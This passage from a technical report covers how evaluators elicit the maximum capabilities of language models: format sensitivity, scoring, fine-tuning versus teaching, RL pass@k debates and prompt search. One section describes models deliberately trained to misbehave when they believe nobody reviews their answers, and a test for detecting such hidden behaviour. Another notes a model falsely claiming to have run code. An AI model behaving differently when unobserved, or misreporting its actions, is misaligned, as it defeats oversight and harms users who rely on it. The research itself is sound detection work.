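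Sadrieh traces part of the problem to conflicts within training. For 57% of the trained weights, at least two phrasings pushed the weight in opposite directions, and averaging these pushes reduced their size by about a fifth. Two methods that resolve the conflicts before each update nearly halved the per-example variance when all the weights were trainable, with little loss of accuracy.

The interaction matters most to a capability ceiling when people can recognize a success. In the example above, someone who tries both phrasings on each question and can tell which answer is right will solve all four, although neither phrasing scores above 50%. An evaluator who reports only the average for each phrasing would miss this.

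### How much of the variation comes from scoring

Some of the apparent dependence on format may come from the scoring. If a model answers "the second option" and the scoring program accepts only "B", the program marks a correct answer wrong. Changing the prompt so that the model writes "B" will then look like a gain in ability.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from how answers were scored. They ran seven models on six tests with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. The first used the usual automatic methods, which either compare the probabilities of the answer options or look for an answer in an expected form. The second used another language model to judge whether the answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy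 across templates fell from 28 points with the usual scoring to half a point with the judge. On the MATH test, sensitivity was about as low when answers were scored by a program that recognizes equivalent formulas as when they were scored by the judge.

The argument probably weakens the older findings. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so their largest spreads may exaggerate how much ability a bad format hides. The argument may also explain part of the improvement that Wei and colleagues reported. Before fine-tuning, their model averaged 45% on Winogrande, a two-option test where guessing would give 50%, most likely because the scoring missed some of its answers. If so, fine-tuning reduced the variation partly by teaching the model to answer in the expected form.

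The objection about unreadable answers works less well against Choi, where every instruction asked for the same two labels, "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". On the Amazon task, over 99.8% of written answers began with a valid label. When the model wrote its answers, sensitivity (S) rose from 0.0121 before training to 0.0141 or 0.0171 afterwards, depending on the training instruction. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two labels, S went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. So the scoring method can determine whether training appears to increase sensitivity, even when almost all answers are readable. These differences are small, and evaluators should be wary of any claim about format that rests on changes of this size.

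Hua and colleagues also report results for single questions, which depend more on input format than their averages do. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong for only 73% of the questions overall, 68% of those from MATH, and 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The models always chose the likeliest next word, so random sampling did not cause the differences. On the other 32% of the MATH problems, at least one template led to a right answer, so someone who could check the answers could have solved all of those problems by trying the 12 templates. Mixed results mean less for multiple-choice questions like those in GPQA, since some of the right answers will be lucky guesses.

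The 12 templates varied the wording, the option labels and the way of asking for an answer, but not the layout of the task material. The scoring argument therefore gives little reason to doubt the chess study, where a program could check whether each move was legal and an illegal move could not be a correct answer worded unusually.

### Whether models trained on different formats end up equally good

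*Training Prompt Matters* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how models score when tested in the format they were trained on. Shi, Chen and colleagues took an instruction written by a person, generated 20 paraphrases of about the same length, and trained a separate copy of a model on the same task with each of the 21 wordings. When each copy was tested with the wording used to train it, the task scores were nearly identical across copies. This held for Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and for both classification and writing tasks.

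Choi's grid gives the same result. When scored by the two label probabilities, the own-format scores were 69.6% and 69.7%. When scored by written answers, they were 70.3% and 69.6%, a difference within the variation between training runs. The disputed step in the inference therefore looks sound for the wording of an instruction. An evaluator who trains on one sensible wording will get about the same score as with another.

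But Shi and colleagues found large differences when they tested the 21 copies on other tasks. These included an earlier task that every copy had trained on before the main one, to measure forgetting, and tasks that none had trained on. In one case, Llama-2-7B learned to summarize Amazon reviews. Training with the wording "Create a concise summary based on the provided Amazon product review" left it 65% worse on the earlier task than training with the original instruction did, while "Using Amazon's products reviews provided, create a Summary of the review" left it 91% better. On an unseen task, the same two wordings gave results 55% worse and 52% better.

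This matters for evaluations that train on some dangerous tasks and test on others, because two wordings that look equally good on the training tasks could lead to quite different test scores.

Shi and colleagues found that models usually kept more of their other abilities if the wording gave a low error on the training examples before any training. Comparing wordings by this error takes only one pass over a sample of the data for each candidate. Choosing the best of 20 paraphrases this way raised average performance over a series of tasks by 0.2 to 5 points, and deliberately choosing the worst lowered it by about one point.

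Paraphrases are a mild test, however, because they all present the task material in the same way. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger change by training Llama-3.2-3B on a broad collection of instructions and answers, once with the usual chat markers that show who is speaking and once as plain text. The chat-trained model was also tested on plain text, so the results cover three of the four combinations of training and test format. The table gives the results as percentages.

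| Test | Before training | Chat in training and test | Chat in training, plain in test | Plain in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.2 | 39.4 | 23.9 | 43.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 18.0 | 30.9 | 16.5 | 31.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.1 | 48.7 | 48.8 | 51.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 25.6 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 12.8 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.9 | 8.5 |

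In mathematics, the gains from fine-tuning carried over poorly to a different input format. Without the chat markers, the chat-trained model fell from 39.4% to 23.9%, below its score before training. The formats differed much less in how much capability they could elicit. When each model was tested in the format it was trained on, the plain format was ahead by about four points.

On the other tests, when each model was prompted in the format it was trained on, scores differed by five points or less, and the same format did not always lead. Some of these differences may be due to chance. The chat format's lead on HumanEval, for example, amounts to six of 164 problems. The models were trained on many kinds of instructions, and a model trained on one task might behave differently.

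On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the chat-trained model scored 30.5% with plain text but 16.5% with the chat format it had trained on. Each problem is the beginning of a program, and Yun and colleagues suggest that chat markers get in the way when a problem already has a clear structure. The scoring may also have contributed, if chat-style answers were harder to run as code. In either case, an evaluator who tested only the training format would have underestimated the model. A trained model therefore needs testing on more than one format, even if the evaluator can do only one training run.

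When each model is tested in the format it was fine-tuned on, scores can also differ between formats if the format changes what the model has to write. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) trained small models on three-digit addition in one of several formats, then fine-tuned them on four-digit addition in the same format or another. The models did best when the two formats matched. GPT-3, which was pretrained on ordinary text, did worse after fine-tuning on sums with reversed digits or simplified working than after fine-tuning on plain sums. The chess models trained with reinforcement learning also did worse when they had to answer in the rarer notation.

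So far, rewording an instruction has made almost no difference to own-format scores, but changing the layout or answer notation has sometimes made a large difference. A plausible reason is that a paraphrase leaves the model with the same task. Splitting a chess game into separate messages or reversing the digits of a sum may require the model to combine the information differently, which it may have had little practice doing in its original training.

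More training might remove the score differences between layouts, as critics of the chess study suspected. To find out, researchers could train a model on each of several layouts with, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, choose the training settings separately for each layout, repeat every run a few times, and test each model on the layout it was trained on. If the scores still level off at different values, a score from one layout is not an upper limit for the others.

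## Does fine-tuning uncover an ability or teach one?

How much data and computing power a small actor needs to get an ability from a model depends largely on whether the model already has it. Bringing out an existing ability may take a handful of examples and an hour on a rented processor. Adding a missing one takes a large set of good training data and the computing power to train on it, and a small actor may have neither. The same question matters in the dispute over input formats, because a model that has to relearn part of a skill in an awkward format may need more data than the evaluator has.

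A model that already has an ability and one that lacks it can score the same before fine-tuning. Suppose two models both solve 2% of a set of chemistry problems, and an evaluator trains each on 20 worked solutions. One rises to 60% and the other to 3%. The first probably knew most of the chemistry already, like the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues often unlocked with a single demonstration. The second might also reach 60% after 50,000 solutions, so the two cases differ in how much training they need, even when the final scores match. Researchers have measured this by the number of parameters (individual weights) that training has to change and by the bits of information that a model takes from its examples.

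### How few parameters training has to change

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2025) compares full fine-tuning with training only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. For example, if a model scored 20% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, recovering half the gap would raise its score to 50%, and recovering 95% would raise it to 77%.

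At 32 bits each, 100 parameters store at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of plain text. That is too little to hold a chemistry course, so most of the recovered performance must come from knowledge already in the model.

The share of the gap recovered follows an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grows. For example, a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 would give 19% at 10 parameters, 81% at 1,000 and 99% at 100,000. Past the middle of the curve, each tenfold increase in parameters adds less. The logistic pattern held across subjects, task formats and model families, including models that reason at length before answering.

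Training only 100 parameters scattered through a model saves little computing power, because the whole model still has to run on every example. The 95% is a share of the gain from one full fine-tuning run. If that run used a poor format, recovering nearly all of its gain would still leave the model well below its best.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a test for behavior that a model shows only in unusual circumstances. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One version, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers in their plans. Each had a control model that always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks drew the bad behavior from the five models at rates indistinguishable from those of their controls.

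Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on 450 open examples of the bad behavior, changing only 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behavior adopted it more strongly than its control did. Neither model in a pair learned anything when they trained too few parameters, and both learned the behavior when they trained too many.

The test also worked on a behavior that nobody had planted. Other researchers had searched many prompts and found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on each behavior in turn, changing 5% of the parameters in a LoRA. This produced 64% of the effect of training the whole LoRA for the false claims about code, and none of the effect for the other two behaviors.

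All of this concerns what a model tends to do, since any of these models could have learned to write a rude reply. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the test gives a wrong answer, and the test doesn't recover the prompt that triggers the behavior. But their results suggest a problem for evaluators who look only at the score after full fine-tuning. A model that already had the ability and one that lacked it can reach the same score, so the evaluator can't tell from the score which one they started with.

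### Counting the bits that training adds

Excess description length (EDL) measures how much generalizable information a model absorbs from its training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, calculate it from the loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The loss is 1 bit if that probability is one half, and 3 bits if it is one eighth.

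The loss is also the length of the shortest message that would convey the right answer to somebody with a copy of the model. Suppose Alice has a set of questions with answers, Bob has only the questions, and both have the same model. Alice sends the first answer, using as few bits as the model's prediction allows. Both then train their copies on it, in exactly the same way, before Alice sends the next answer. As the model improves, the messages get shorter. Their total length is the minimum description length (MDL):

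MDL = ℓ(θ₀; x₁, y₁) + ℓ(θ₁; x₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(θₙ₋₁; xₙ, yₙ),

where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its answer, θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on that example, and ℓ is the loss.

Even the finished model will be unsure of some answers. If its average loss on new questions is L, Alice would still need about n × L bits to send n answers to someone who had the finished model from the start. Subtracting those bits leaves the information that went into the model and helps with new questions:

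EDL = MDL − n × L.

In an invented case with four examples, the losses are 3.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the final loss is 0.5 bits. The losses add up to 4.6 bits, and four answers at the final loss would total 2.0 bits, so EDL is 2.6 bits. In another invented case, the loss falls steadily from 3.0 to 0.5 bits over 1,000 examples. The average loss is 1.75 bits, so the total is about 1,750 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.5 gives an EDL of about 1,250 bits.

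Both models end up giving the right answer a probability of about 71%, up from 12.5%. But the model that learned more slowly took in almost 500 times as much information to get there.

The table extends both cases to other amounts of data, assuming that the loss on new questions at any point equals the loss on the next training example, and that both models stay at 0.5 bits once they reach it.

| Examples | Fast learner, total EDL | Fast learner, per example | Slow learner, total EDL | Slow learner, per example |
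|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 bits | 0.65 | 0.02 bits | 0.005 |
| 100 | 2.6 bits | 0.026 | 12.5 bits | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 bits | 0.0026 | 1,250 bits | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.6 bits | 0.00026 | 1,250 bits | 0.125 |

For the fast learner, EDL per example falls from the start, because later examples only repeat what the model has already learned. For the slow learner, it rises first and falls only when there is nothing left to learn. Donoway and colleagues propose treating the first pattern as a sign of elicitation and the second as a sign of teaching.

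They explain the rise by modeling a task made up of many separate facts. Early on, each example teaches one fact, which rarely helps with a new question because most questions concern other facts. As the model learns more of them, the same amount of training helps more often. In a task with 100 equally common facts, each worth 1 bit, EDL per example is about 0.05 bits after 10 examples, peaks at 0.30 after about 179, and drops to 0.10 after 1,000.

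If the answers are random, EDL should be zero, because memorizing them doesn't help the model with new questions. EDL can be negative if training goes on so long that the model gets worse at new questions. It is also an average over the test questions, so it can understate gains in rare abilities. If a dangerous skill is relevant to 1% of the questions and learning it saves 5 bits on each of those, the average loss falls by only 0.05 bits. An evaluator worried about that skill should therefore calculate EDL on those questions alone.

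### One decisive example, and format before skill

Donoway and colleagues suggest that a single example can unlock an ability because the model may already be able to handle a question in several ways, and the question alone may not make clear which one the user wants. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example with the answer "4" shows that the user wants the sum, which the model can already compute.

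Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight such rules, and each gives a different answer to the first question. The right answer has a probability of one eighth, so the model's loss on it is 3 bits. Training on that answer identifies the rule, and the model makes no more errors. EDL is only 3 bits, but the loss on every later question may be 3 bits lower than it would have been without training. A small actor with one well-chosen example could therefore get most of the benefit of a much larger set.

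Donoway and colleagues also say that one yes-or-no answer can settle which of many rules is right, although such an answer carries at most 1 bit. A single answer can do this only by luck. If seven of eight rules imply "no" and the answer is "yes", one rule remains, but the model gave "yes" a probability of one eighth, so that answer carried 3 bits. On average, a yes-or-no answer provides at most 1 bit, so choosing among eight rules usually takes at least three answers.

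Their model of format learning explains how an early jump in performance can mislead. Suppose every answer in the training data reads "The answer is", followed by a number. At first, those three words contribute 8 bits to the loss and the number contributes 6. After five examples, the language model has learned the phrase, and the loss has dropped from 14 bits to about 6. An evaluator looking at the total might conclude that the language model already knew most of the task, even though it hasn't become any better at predicting the numbers.

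EDL per example may therefore fall while the model learns the format and then rise as it learns the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. This works when the format is a fixed phrase around the answer, but it is harder to apply to chess games split into separate messages, where the layout may affect how well the model can follow the position.

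### What the experiments found, and when LoRA falls short

*Bits That Count* (2026), a companion paper, tests these ideas on real models, using tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. It finds that a few bits from a single example are often enough to unlock a large share of a model's maximum performance. Teaching a model to perform comparably well takes orders of magnitude more information.

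Donoway and colleagues tested models including Llama 3 versions with 1 to 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 versions with 1.5 to 14 billion. EDL per token fell steadily in the elicitation cases and rose at first in the teaching cases. When the researchers shuffled the answers at random, EDL dropped to nearly zero, as it should.

The most persuasive experiment changed what a model knew beforehand. Teaching the model a skill first, such as multiplication written with an operator, turned a related task from a case of teaching into one of elicitation and cut the information needed for that task by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is better evidence than a comparison of two models, which may differ in many other ways.

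The experiments also indicate that LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning when a task requires more information than the small set of added weights can absorb. Donoway and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. They don't yet have a theory that explains these values or the large difference between them.

Elicitation needs so little information in total that its lower threshold doesn't mean it needs a bigger LoRA. The LoRA block from the start of the report has 65,536 trained numbers. The fast learner's 2.6 bits come to 0.00004 bits per number, far below the elicitation threshold. The slow learner's 1,250 bits come to 0.02 bits per number, far below the teaching threshold. At 1.25 bits per example, reaching 1 bit per number would take about 52,000 examples. Two hundred such blocks spread through a model could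 hold 200 times as much information.

Most small actors are probably limited by their supply of good examples rather than by the size of the LoRA. An evaluator with a large data set has more reason to worry about LoRA size, since a LoRA that is too small could lower the score and lead the evaluator to underestimate the most the model can do. The critic who suspected this in the chess study couldn't check it by comparing the bits absorbed with the number of trained weights, because only OpenAI knew that number.

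### Elicitation as a matter of reach

Li and Liu instead distinguish elicitation from creation by what a model could produce before training. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so they consider only what it can produce within a finite budget for sampling, search and training. They call this range the model's accessible support. Training is elicitation if it makes behavior within the range more likely, and creation if it extends the range.

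They describe four situations:

- The model already behaves as wanted most of the time, and training makes it more reliable. Getting answers in a requested format is often like this.
- The model seldom succeeds, but does so often enough to show up in many attempts. Training can then make a rare success common and produce a large gain on a benchmark.
- Success depends on a long series of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling hardly ever gets to the end. Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps may get the model through.
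- The model never produces the behavior and the training data don't contain it, so training has nothing to work with.

On this account, the training method alone doesn't determine whether fine-tuning teaches an ability or uncovers one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can teach a model new abilities if the examples come from a stronger model or a long search, while reinforcement learning (RL) may only make rare successes common. Li and Liu point out that many comparisons of the two methods are unfair for this reason. If RL beats ordinary SFT, the advantage may come from having a program that selects correct answers. A fairer comparison would train the SFT model on answers selected by the same program.

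Because the definition depends on a budget, the same training run can count as creating an ability for one person and eliciting it for another. If a model finds a working attack once in 10,000 attempts, the attack is within reach for someone who can make 100,000 attempts but not for someone who can make 100. The definition therefore fits the idea of a capability ceiling for named actors. But Li and Liu offer a way of thinking rather than a measurement, and they don't say how many attempts should count as practical.

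Measuring an ability by reach and by bits can also lead to different conclusions. If a model would write a particular correct solution once in a million attempts, that solution has a loss of about 20 bits. Someone who already has the solution can supply those 20 bits by training on that one example, but anyone else would need about a million attempts to see it once, plus a way to recognize it. How easily someone can elicit the ability therefore depends on what they already have as well as on what the model can already do.

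### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The debate over whether fine-tuning uncovers abilities or teaches them has been sharpest for reinforcement learning (RL) with automatically checked rewards, which developers use to improve models at mathematics and programming. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models. If RL adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't solve even with many attempts, so they measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, for large k.

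The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of mathematics problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. They found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, could extend that range.

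With enough attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, those it got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of 25, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

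A more serious problem is that many of the crossings may not be real. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) required statistical evidence both that the RL-trained model was ahead at some small k and that it was behind at some larger one. The paper tested nine public models at the usual limits on answer length, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. Only one model met this standard, and only narrowly. None did after a correction for the number of tests.

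Length limits mattered a great deal because base models tend to write longer answers, and an answer cut off before its end counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model reached the limit in 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for its RL-trained version. On the same 1,000 problems, the two models showed no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an unconvincing one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. An evaluator who sets a tight limit could therefore conclude that a model lacks an ability when its answers were only cut off.

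Yang then tested four RL-trained models on 1,060 new competition problems with the longest limit. The two models with 1.5 billion weights did fall behind their base model, at between 11 and 63 attempts. The two with 7 billion showed no reliable loss. In a separate experiment, Yang trained one base model in several ways and gave each version up to 4,096 attempts on 3,000 problems. All four RL versions fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind, while a version trained on example answers stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

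RL seems to hurt performance on only some hard problems. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On average, RL improved performance on hard problems, and the losses came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve. On these, the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer, and giving it the first part of a correct solution usually didn't help.

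A few such problems can decide the comparison at large k. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If training lowers the rate to one in 10,000, the chance drops to 2.5%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also attributes the decline to problems that the base model rarely solved and the trained model no longer solved, though its evidence comes from one model family.

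There is also direct evidence that RL can extend the set of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked a fixed set of problems that the base model could not solve, and some became solvable during ordinary RL. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower it. Pass@256 may therefore fall because of overtraining on easy problems, even when the model has made real gains on hard ones.

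This doesn't explain how RL could reach a solution that the model never produces. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), standard RL has nothing to reward on the problems that most need new reasoning. One way around this is to learn the parts first. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can make simple steps more reliable on problems the model can already solve, and that these steps then combine into solutions it couldn't produce before.

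The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a problem needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the problem 36% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, so one could call this elicitation. But a small actor couldn't have gotten the solution by sampling from the original model, so the training counts as creation in Li and Liu's sense.

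*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that the base model must overtake the trained one if RL lowers the success rate on a range of very hard problems that the base model occasionally solves. If RL doesn't lower that rate, the base model doesn't overtake the trained one. The conflicting results could therefore both be right, because they come from training runs that affected the hardest problems differently.

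The evidence now counts against the claim that RL gives a model no new abilities, but it also shows that RL can improve a model's score on single attempts while making it worse in other ways. Yue and Yang both studied models with at most 32 billion weights, and leading developers probably use far more RL than these models received. The gains and losses may therefore differ for the largest models.

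The losses from fine-tuning are a bigger problem than the gains for anyone estimating a ceiling on capability. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model with RL, measures one attempt per problem and reports that it solves 60%. Someone with the original weights, an automatic check and money for 1,000 attempts may solve problems that the evaluator's version never will. If small actors can get the base model and recognize a success, the evaluator should also test the base model with many attempts.

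### Why measuring information doesn't establish a ceiling

EDL depends on the training method as well as on the model. With a learning rate that is too low, the fast learner's loss might fall evenly from 3.0 to 0.5 bits over 40 examples. EDL would then be 50 bits rather than 2.6, although the model started with the same knowledge and ended up just as good. A high EDL may mean that the ability was missing or that the evaluator trained badly. A low EDL is easier to interpret if the score also rose a lot, because the evaluator has found a way to bring out the ability with little information from the training data.

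An evaluator also cannot use EDL to avoid training the model. Calculating EDL requires the loss on every example and the loss of the finished model, so it covers only formats that somebody has tried. So far, it applies only to supervised fine-tuning.

Even then, a low EDL doesn't rule out a better format, because EDL subtracts the final loss however high that loss is. Losses of 5.0, 2.6, 2.5 and 2.5 bits with a final loss of 2.5 also give an EDL of 2.6 bits. This model learned as quickly as the earlier one, but it gives the right answer a probability of only 18%, which another format might have raised to 71%. Donoway and colleagues list as an open question whether the growth of EDL with more data can predict the best performance a model will reach.

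EDL may be more useful for showing that a model could score higher. If EDL per example is still rising when the data run out, the model is still learning, and someone with more examples will probably do better. In the chess study, a rise like this in the models trained on separate messages would have supported the critic who suspected that those models needed more examples.

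## Does searching over prompts beat training the weights?

Someone who can only send text to a model can still improve its results systematically, by having a program search for better instructions. Most such programs go through the same steps:

1. Run the model with a simple prompt on a small set of problems and score the answers.
2. Write variants of the prompt.
3. Score the variants on the same problems and keep the best.
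4. Repeat until the budget runs out.
5. Test the winner on problems that the search never used.

The programs differ mainly in the second step. Simple ones reword the prompt or swap its worked examples without using information about what went wrong. Newer ones have a language model read records of failed attempts before it revises the prompt, because those records often show where the mistake was. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such program, also called GEPA, and found that it beat reinforcement learning on five of six tasks.

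### Two rounds of a search

One of the six tasks, PUPA, tests privacy. A trusted model has to rewrite a user's request so that a more powerful outside model can help without receiving any names or other personal details from the original. The score combines the quality of the final answer with how little personal information leaks. In the run described here, the trusted model was GPT-4.1 mini. With its starting prompt, one short instruction to turn the query into a privacy-preserving request, it scored 82.3 out of 100.

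In each round, GEPA runs the current prompt on three training queries and collects the model's answers, its reasoning, and a written breakdown of the score. A language model uses these to rewrite the prompt. GEPA then tries the new prompt on the same three queries. If the score improves, GEPA tests the prompt on a validation set, which has 111 queries for this task.

The first successful revision raised the validation score to 91.0. It told the model to replace names, places, dates and links with general terms while keeping enough detail for the outside model to do the task. The second raised the score to 94.4 by adding advice for particular cases, such as summarizing a user's essay instead of passing it on, and writing "an interdisciplinary health minor" instead of a course code. The next revision raised it only to 94.7. On 221 queries the search had not used, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's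 score from 78.6 to 94.5.

A round that reaches the full validation set uses 3 + 3 + 111 = 117 attempts at the task, so most of the attempts go to comparing prompts and very few to learning from failures.

### Keeping a varied pool of prompts

A search that always revises the prompt with the best average score can get stuck, because a prompt with a poor average may contain useful advice that the top-scoring prompt lacks. GEPA therefore keeps every prompt that scores highest on at least one validation problem, unless another prompt scores at least as well on all problems and better on some.

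Suppose prompt A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only problem 4, and prompt C solves problems 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A solves everything C does. It keeps B, despite its average of 25%, because no other prompt solves problem 4. It then picks the next prompt to revise at random, weighting each prompt by the number of problems on which it is best, so A has a 75% chance of being picked and B has 25%.

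Agrawal and colleagues changed only the selection rule and compared the results on four tasks with the downloadable model Qwen3 8B. Always revising the best prompt raised the average score by 6.1 points, keeping the four best raised it by 5.1, and GEPA's rule raised it by 12.4.

### Results on six tasks

The reinforcement learning method in the comparison was GRPO, which gives the model several attempts at each problem and makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on every task. The table shows test scores for Qwen3 8B.

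| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding the evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (privacy) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
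| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on average and 19 points higher on HotpotQA. The headline figure, up to 35 times fewer attempts, comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. But nobody knows at that point that the search can stop. Over the whole search, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer attempts than GRPO. This slightly understates GEPA's advantage, because its count includes validation and GRPO's 24,000 does not.

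Most of GEPA's advantage over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. GEPA leads by just 8 of 294 test items on IFBench and by about one problem on LiveBench-Math. GRPO's lead on AIME is also small, at 9 of 150 answers, and the 150 answers cover only 30 different problems.

The two large wins came on tasks where a model searches Wikipedia, reads what it finds and searches again. The original instruction for the second search contained only the names of the inputs and a request for a query. GEPA added an explanation that the query should target what the first search had missed. For example, if the first article gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region. A person could have told the model this in one sentence, but GRPO had to learn the behavior from scores alone.

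### What limits the comparison

GRPO scored barely higher than the original prompt on HotpotQA and slightly lower on IFBench, so the training may not have worked well. The training used a LoRA of rank 16, so the thin blocks of added weights were 16 numbers wide. Agrawal and colleagues also trained all the weights on a shortened version of HoVer and found a similar gap, so the LoRA probably doesn't explain the gap, at least on that task.

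The training budget may be a bigger problem. GRPO ran for 500 steps, with 12 attempts at each of four problems per step, or 24,000 attempts in total. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands. They also accumulated gradients over 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps as the 500, training updated the weights only 25 times. They tried several settings by hand, but more updates or a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

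The two methods also received different information. On HotpotQA, GEPA's feedback listed the relevant articles that the model had not yet found, while GRPO received only a score. An evaluator could have used the same lists to write example searches for supervised fine-tuning, but the study did not test supervised fine-tuning, so it leaves open whether prompt search beats the kind of training that worked so well on password-locked models.

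Agrawal and colleagues compared training with prompt search on only one model, which has 8 billion weights. They also ran GEPA on GPT-4.1 mini, where it raised the average score over the six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, but there they compared it only with other prompt-search programs.

Despite these limits, the HotpotQA result is a reason not to infer a model's maximum capability from one training run. An evaluator who relied on this GRPO run would have reported about 43%, while an outsider with a fraction of the attempts and no access to the weights could have reached 62%. The search is also cheap, as all of GEPA's runs on GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 in total, or about $14 per task.

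### Whether an optimized prompt elicits or teaches

GEPA can add knowledge to a prompt as well as improve its wording. It tells the model that revises the prompt to include any specialized facts about the task, in case the model being prompted lacks them. Some of the gain may therefore come from supplied knowledge. That part wouldn't be evidence of what the model already knew, just as translating French with a French-English dictionary in the prompt isn't evidence that a model knows French.

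In a preliminary experiment, Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a new type of AMD chip and measured how fully the programs used the chip's capacity. With up to ten rounds of correction per program, GPT-4o averaged 4.3%. Looking up passages in technical manuals raised this to 16.3%, and GEPA raised it to 30.5%. GEPA's feedback could include manual sections chosen to fit the error messages, and the search ran on the same programs used to score it. GPT-4o did the task much better with a manual and a search than it did alone.

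Prompts found using one model can also help another. Prompts that GEPA found using Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts found using GPT-4.1 mini itself. A small actor could therefore search on a cheap model and use the result on a better one. In chess, by contrast, Lesort and colleagues found that the best prompt for one model often made others worse. GEPA's prompts may transfer better because they mostly explain the task, and an explanation is useful to any model that can follow it.

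### When prompt search does little or fails

The choice of search program can matter as much as the decision to search. GPT-4.1 mini scored 38% on HotpotQA with the original prompt. MIPROv2, an established search program, left the score at 38% when it searched over instructions alone and raised it to 58% when it could also add worked examples. Another program, GEPA, raised the score to 69% by changing only the instructions. An evaluator who had tried only MIPROv2's instruction search might have concluded that changing the prompt made no difference.

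Search can also lower a model's score on new problems. MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3 8B's AIME score from 27% to 20%. A version of GEPA that merges parts of successful prompts lowered the same model's IFBench score from 37% to 28%, though it slightly improved GPT-4.1 mini's average over the six tasks. These results fit those of Hu and Tang and of Lesort and colleagues, whose searches sometimes brought little real gain.

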